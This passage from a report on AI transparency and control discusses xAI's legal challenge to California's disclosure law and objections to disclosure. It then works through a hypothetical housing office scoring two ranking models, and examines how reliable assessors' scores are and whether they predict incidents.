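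California replies that the law requires only high-level facts that help people compare products, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo existing transparency rules and prevent new ones.

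xAI's argument is plausible for a detailed list of sources, which a rival could copy. It is much weaker for information about faults. A competitor would gain little from learning that a scoring model is often wrong about first-time renters, while the agency could use this to protect its applicants.

Disclosure can also help attackers, for example if a developer publishes a way around its safeguards before fixing the weakness. That is a good reason to delay the details, but a deployer still needs to know quickly that the weakness exists so it can limit what the system does. Privacy is a reason to withhold individual records, such as other applicants' scores, but seldom totals.

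Another objection is that people will game a system if they know how it works. If the agency reveals that leaving the landlord box empty lowers the score by 20 points, some applicants will invent a landlord. This would ruin the score if nobody checks references, but a score based on unchecked references was already unreliable. A record of five years' paid rent is much harder to fake, and paying the rent is the easiest way to build one. The objection is strongest for fraud detection, where a criminal who learns that payments above $500 trigger a check can send $499 instead. Explaining one decision also reveals less than publishing the whole formula, though someone who collected hundreds of refusal letters could probably work out much of it.

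Confidential access addresses many of these objections because it lets an auditor or regulator examine a model and its data without giving them to competitors or the public. The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets and the outside reviews that Canada's directive allows both work this way. In September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

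But confidential access requires everyone else to trust the auditor, and a developer that can veto the report can hide bad results. An audit kept entirely secret gives a refused applicant nothing she can use to challenge the decision. The letting agency's contract should therefore let the auditor tell the agency about every fault and whom it affects, even if the weights and training records stay confidential.

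## How would a deployer score one system, and how far can the score be trusted?

A deployer can rate a system from 0 to 3 on each aspect of transparency and control, note the evidence for each rating, and use the weak ratings to decide what to demand, monitor or refuse. This works well for finding weak spots before signing a contract. It is a poor way to forecast harm, because assessors often differ by a level and no published study seems to have tested whether AI systems with better transparency scores later cause less harm.

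### A city office compares two models

In a hypothetical case, a city housing office receives 6,000 applications a year for subsidised flats and wants a model to rank them by urgency. It could rent a large language model from a host that may change the version at any time, or use a small model that its own analyst trained on the office's past decisions. The small model is a formula that adds up points for 12 facts, such as overcrowding or an eviction date.

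| Score | Explanations and records | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good enough to trace a fault, and someone has checked them | Staff have tried it and it works |
| 1 | Checked, with small gaps | Tried, with small limits |
| 2 | General, patchy or unchecked | Partial, or promised but never tried |
| 3 | Nothing useful | None |

A supplier's unchecked claim can score 2 at best. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale in the opposite direction, where 0 means a report contains no evaluation and 3 means it gives enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64, so the office should expect to do some of the checking itself.

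| Attribute | Hosted model | Score | In-house model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The model writes reasons. Staff changed one fact in each of 50 applications. The rank moved in 20 cases, and the reasons mentioned the fact in eight of them. (Checked) | 2 | Staff worked out 30 scores by hand and got the same results. (Checked) | 0 |
| Model documentation | A long model card gives test results, but none on housing. (Asserted) | 2 | A colleague rebuilt the model from the analyst's notes, but had to ask about two settings. (Checked) | 1 |
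| Data documentation | The supplier has not answered questions about its training data. (Unknown) | 3? | Nobody knows which old applications disappeared when the office changed computer systems. (Unknown) | 3? |
| Control over the model | The contract lets the host change the version without notice. (Checked) | 3 | Staff restored last year's version in 40 minutes. (Checked) | 0 |
| Control over the data | Staff can correct the applications they send. The supplier says it deletes them after 30 days. (Partly asserted) | 2 | Staff can correct records and retrain in an afternoon, but another agency supplies the income figures. (Checked) | 1 |

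### What the three rules change

The office's first rule is to count an unknown as weak, so both models get a 3 for data documentation, with a question mark to distinguish it from a confirmed weakness. By contrast, OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that rates the security practices of open-source software, marks an inconclusive check as −1 so that the missing evidence doesn't lower the project's total, according to *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022). An earlier version gave full marks for three practices when a project had no relevant files to check, according to *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025).

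If the office left out the unknowns, the hosted model would average 2.25 and the in-house model 0.5. Counting them as 3 raises the averages to 2.4 and 1.0. The rule rightly affects the in-house model more, because the formula could have been fitted to a false pattern in the missing applications. The rule also gives the office a reason to spend a few days searching its old backups.

The second rule is that a strong score does not cancel a weak one. The office acts on each weak score and doesn't calculate a total, because an average of 1.0 would look acceptable despite the missing records.

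Using the worst score as the total instead would give both models a 3. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) ran into this problem in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, when they rated the security of five open-source AI projects. In the strictest version of their method, each defence was only as strong as its weakest part. All five projects got the worst possible result, and strengthening some of their safeguards didn't change any of the results.

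The third rule is to rate severity separately. A wrong ranking could leave a family in a shelter for months, so the office rates the harm as severe. If the office used the same hosted model to sort its own emails, the harm would be minor, but the host could still change the model without notice. Severity determines how much weakness the office should accept, but doesn't change the five scores.

### From scores to decisions

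For ranking applications, the office might decide as follows:

| Weakness | Decision |
|---|---|
| The host can change the model (3) | Contract: require a fixed version for a year and 90 days' notice before the host retires it |
| The hosted model's reasons leave out facts that mattered (2) | Limit on use: a caseworker reads every application that the model ranks low |
| The hosted model's training data is unknown (3?) | Monitoring: caseworkers rank 100 random applications a month without seeing the model's ranking |
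| Old records are missing from the in-house model's data (3?) | Search the backups before launch, and monitor in the same way |

If the host won't fix the version, the office should not use the model for ranking, because any update could make its test results out of date. It could still use the model to sort emails. If the host agrees, the score for control improves only to 2, because the office hasn't tested whether the host keeps its promise. The office could then resubmit the same old applications every week to check that the model hasn't changed.

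A deployer that asks for better terms may get them. A representative of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, directly affect the business or are required by regulation. A city that makes tests on housing applications a condition of purchase gives the supplier a commercial reason to run them.

### When the model with better scores is less accurate

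Suppose the office tests each model on 1,000 old applications that a panel of caseworkers has re-examined. The hosted model misplaces 6% and the in-house model 9%. At 6,000 applications a year, the hosted model would misplace about 360 families and the in-house model about 540, so the office would misplace about 180 more families a year by choosing the model it can explain and control. Because the test is small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 320.

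This is a serious cost, and good scores for transparency don't make it go away. But the test leaves out faults that appear later. Suppose each model develops one serious fault a year, which misplaces another 50 applications a month until someone repairs it:

families misplaced per year = ordinary errors + 50 × months until repair

The office can repair its own model in a month, so the in-house total is 540 + 50 = 590. The hosted total depends on how long the office takes to notice the fault and get the host to fix it.

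| Time to repair the hosted model | Hosted model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 410 | 590 |
| 3 months | 510 | 590 |
| 6 months | 660 | 590 |

The hosted model is the better choice if the office can repair or replace it within about four and a half months. If serious faults occur only every other year, the limit rises to about eight months. The office doesn't know how often serious faults will occur, so it should try several rates and see whether its choice changes. It should also compare the two models' errors for groups such as disabled applicants.

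The deployer may be able to get some of the hosted model's accuracy without giving up control. The in-house model could do the ranking, while the hosted model reads the applicants' letters and flags any case that seems more urgent than its rank suggests. A caseworker would decide what to do about each flag. If the host changed its model, the flags might get worse, but the ranking would stay the same.

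Real buyers also lack an agreed way to make such choices. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reports that people inside Chile's procurement agency have been unsure how to weigh a supplier's price against newer criteria such as discriminatory impact.

### Would another assessor give the same scores?

Security specialists have studied how far scores can be trusted for longer than AI assessors have. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 professional users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate common software flaws. They split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw could affect anything beyond the component that contained it. This happened for all five flaws analysed, so a different assessor could easily have given a different answer.

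Participants also changed their own ratings. When 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave at least one a different severity. Years of experience made no difference. People who consulted the official guidance while scoring did better, though about 30% of the participants had never read it.

Huang and colleagues had two assessors rate 15 security controls in each of two AI projects, also from 0 to 3. The assessors agreed on 60% of the scores, and all but one of the rest differed by one level. At that rate, a second assessor would change about two of the housing office's five scores for each model. The disagreements were mostly about practices that a document described but no file could confirm. It should therefore help to record whether someone has checked each claim, and to score unclear cases as weak, as Huang and colleagues did.

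Messy documentation may also cause one assessor to miss what another finds. *AI Transparency Atlas* found information about how to use a model under 97 different headings.

Another group of assessors agreed more often. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people practised on two examples, then used OWASP's score for AI agents to rate threats to a payment system. Pairs of assessors reached the same severity band about 92% of the time. But a formula calculated the bands from their ratings, and two people can reach the same wide band even if they disagree about a single factor such as opacity.

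High agreement can also be misleading when most answers are the same. If two assessors each call 90% of systems "weak" at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

These two assessors would have a kappa of zero, while perfect agreement would give 1. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), repeat ratings of risk level matched 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16. The assessors in Huang and colleagues' test matched only 60% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.58. Both figures use the version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A supplier that advertises a high rate of agreement should also report kappa.

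The choice of scoring system can matter even more than the choice of assessor. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because CVSS measures a flaw's severity while another of the systems predicts whether anyone will exploit it. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, also found strong disagreement among four systems applied to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. They suggest combining systems, though several of these researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which produced one of the four.

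The housing office could have two people each score both models independently, ideally one from its technical staff and one caseworker. They don't need to settle every difference. If one gives the hosted model a 2 for explainability and the other a 3, they can leave it, because a caseworker should read the low-ranked applications either way. But if they disagree about whether the host can change the model version, they need to reread the contract.

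### Do better scores mean fewer or shorter incidents?

The closest evidence comes from software security, and it is mixed. Zahan and Williams compared Scorecard results for about 146,000 JavaScript packages with other measures of their security. Packages with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and were quicker to update the outside code they relied on. Both results held when they matched packages with similar characteristics to test for a causal effect. But the update times were averages over each package's whole lifetime, so the study doesn't show that a score can predict what happens next.

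The link between scores and repair times was less clear. In an ordinary regression, higher scores went with faster repairs of vulnerable outside code, but the matched comparison suggested that characteristics of the projects, such as their size, probably explained the difference. Only about 22,000 packages had repair data. In an earlier analysis of 2,422 packages, better practices went with more vulnerabilities, a result that Zahan and Williams attribute to the analysis's small and incomplete data. Even the favourable results concern practices such as reviewing code, and may not carry over to model cards or training records.

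A score designed to predict incidents can still miss most of them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited ones had ever scored above 50% before they were listed. That is a demanding test for a forecast that covers only a month. The housing office's scores are not forecasts, so the office has even less reason to read them as probabilities.

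*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. These results show that a supplier's filings would be a poor place for the office to look for risks to its applicants, because companies write them for investors. The study didn't test whether transparent companies cause less harm.

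A proper test would need many deployers to score their systems in advance, then record when each fault began, when someone noticed it and when the repair worked. It would also have to compare systems with similar uses and allow for people finding more faults in systems they can inspect. The housing office can start keeping these records for its own models now.

Some of its scores are useful even without such a test. Staff restored the in-house model's earlier version in 40 minutes, and that time directly measures one step in a repair. A score of 1 for model documentation is a less direct measure, because good notes only help if someone uses them to find a fault.

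### Does scoring invite box-ticking?

A score can become less informative, especially once a good score is a condition of sale. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that companies' disclosures to investors about cybersecurity risks were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Similarly, if every city demands a datasheet, every supplier will produce one, and having a datasheet will no longer distinguish a careful supplier from a careless one.

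The form of the questions also affects how far the score can be trusted. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera et al., 2024) collects 245 questions for assessing AI risk, most of which take a yes or no. It warns that this format can encourage a "checkbox mentality" and says that answers need evidence. Someone who has never rolled back a model can easily answer yes to "Can you roll back the model?" but would find it harder to answer "When did you last roll it back, and how long did it take?"

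A scoring tool can also measure the wrong thing. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed AI governance tools from governments and international organisations for the World Privacy Forum. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found unsuitable for judging AI systems. VentureBeat reports that the review covered 18 tools, so 38% would be about seven. It also reports that some of the tools and techniques came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which develop many of the systems being assessed.

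The 38% includes tools that only mention one of these measures, so it doesn't show that more than a third of the tools give wrong results. More important for the housing office, Kaye and Dixon found that quality checks on the tools were inconsistent, and they warn that a poor tool can create false confidence. If the office bought software that charted the reasons for each ranking, it would still need to repeat its test with the 50 altered applications before improving the hosted model's score.

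Public scrutiny can still change what organisations do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In another case, AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit made the gaps public. Both disclosures covered results, which are harder to improve with paperwork than answers to questions about policy.

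Canada's experience suggests that the material behind a score may be more useful than the score itself. For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two officials who oversee the government's questionnaire. One acknowledged that the quality of departments' assessments varies. Both said assessments improve when legal and subject specialists work on them with technical staff.

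Kaye also spoke to William Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the process. With one assessment, the immigration department had published a supporting document on how its system affected different groups. The document helped Tao and his colleagues discover that travel history and country of origin affected how the system sorted applicants, which they could not have learned from a total score. The housing office should likewise publish its evidence with its scores. An applicant's lawyer could do little with a 3 for data documentation, but with the evidence she could ask whether the missing records included people like her client.
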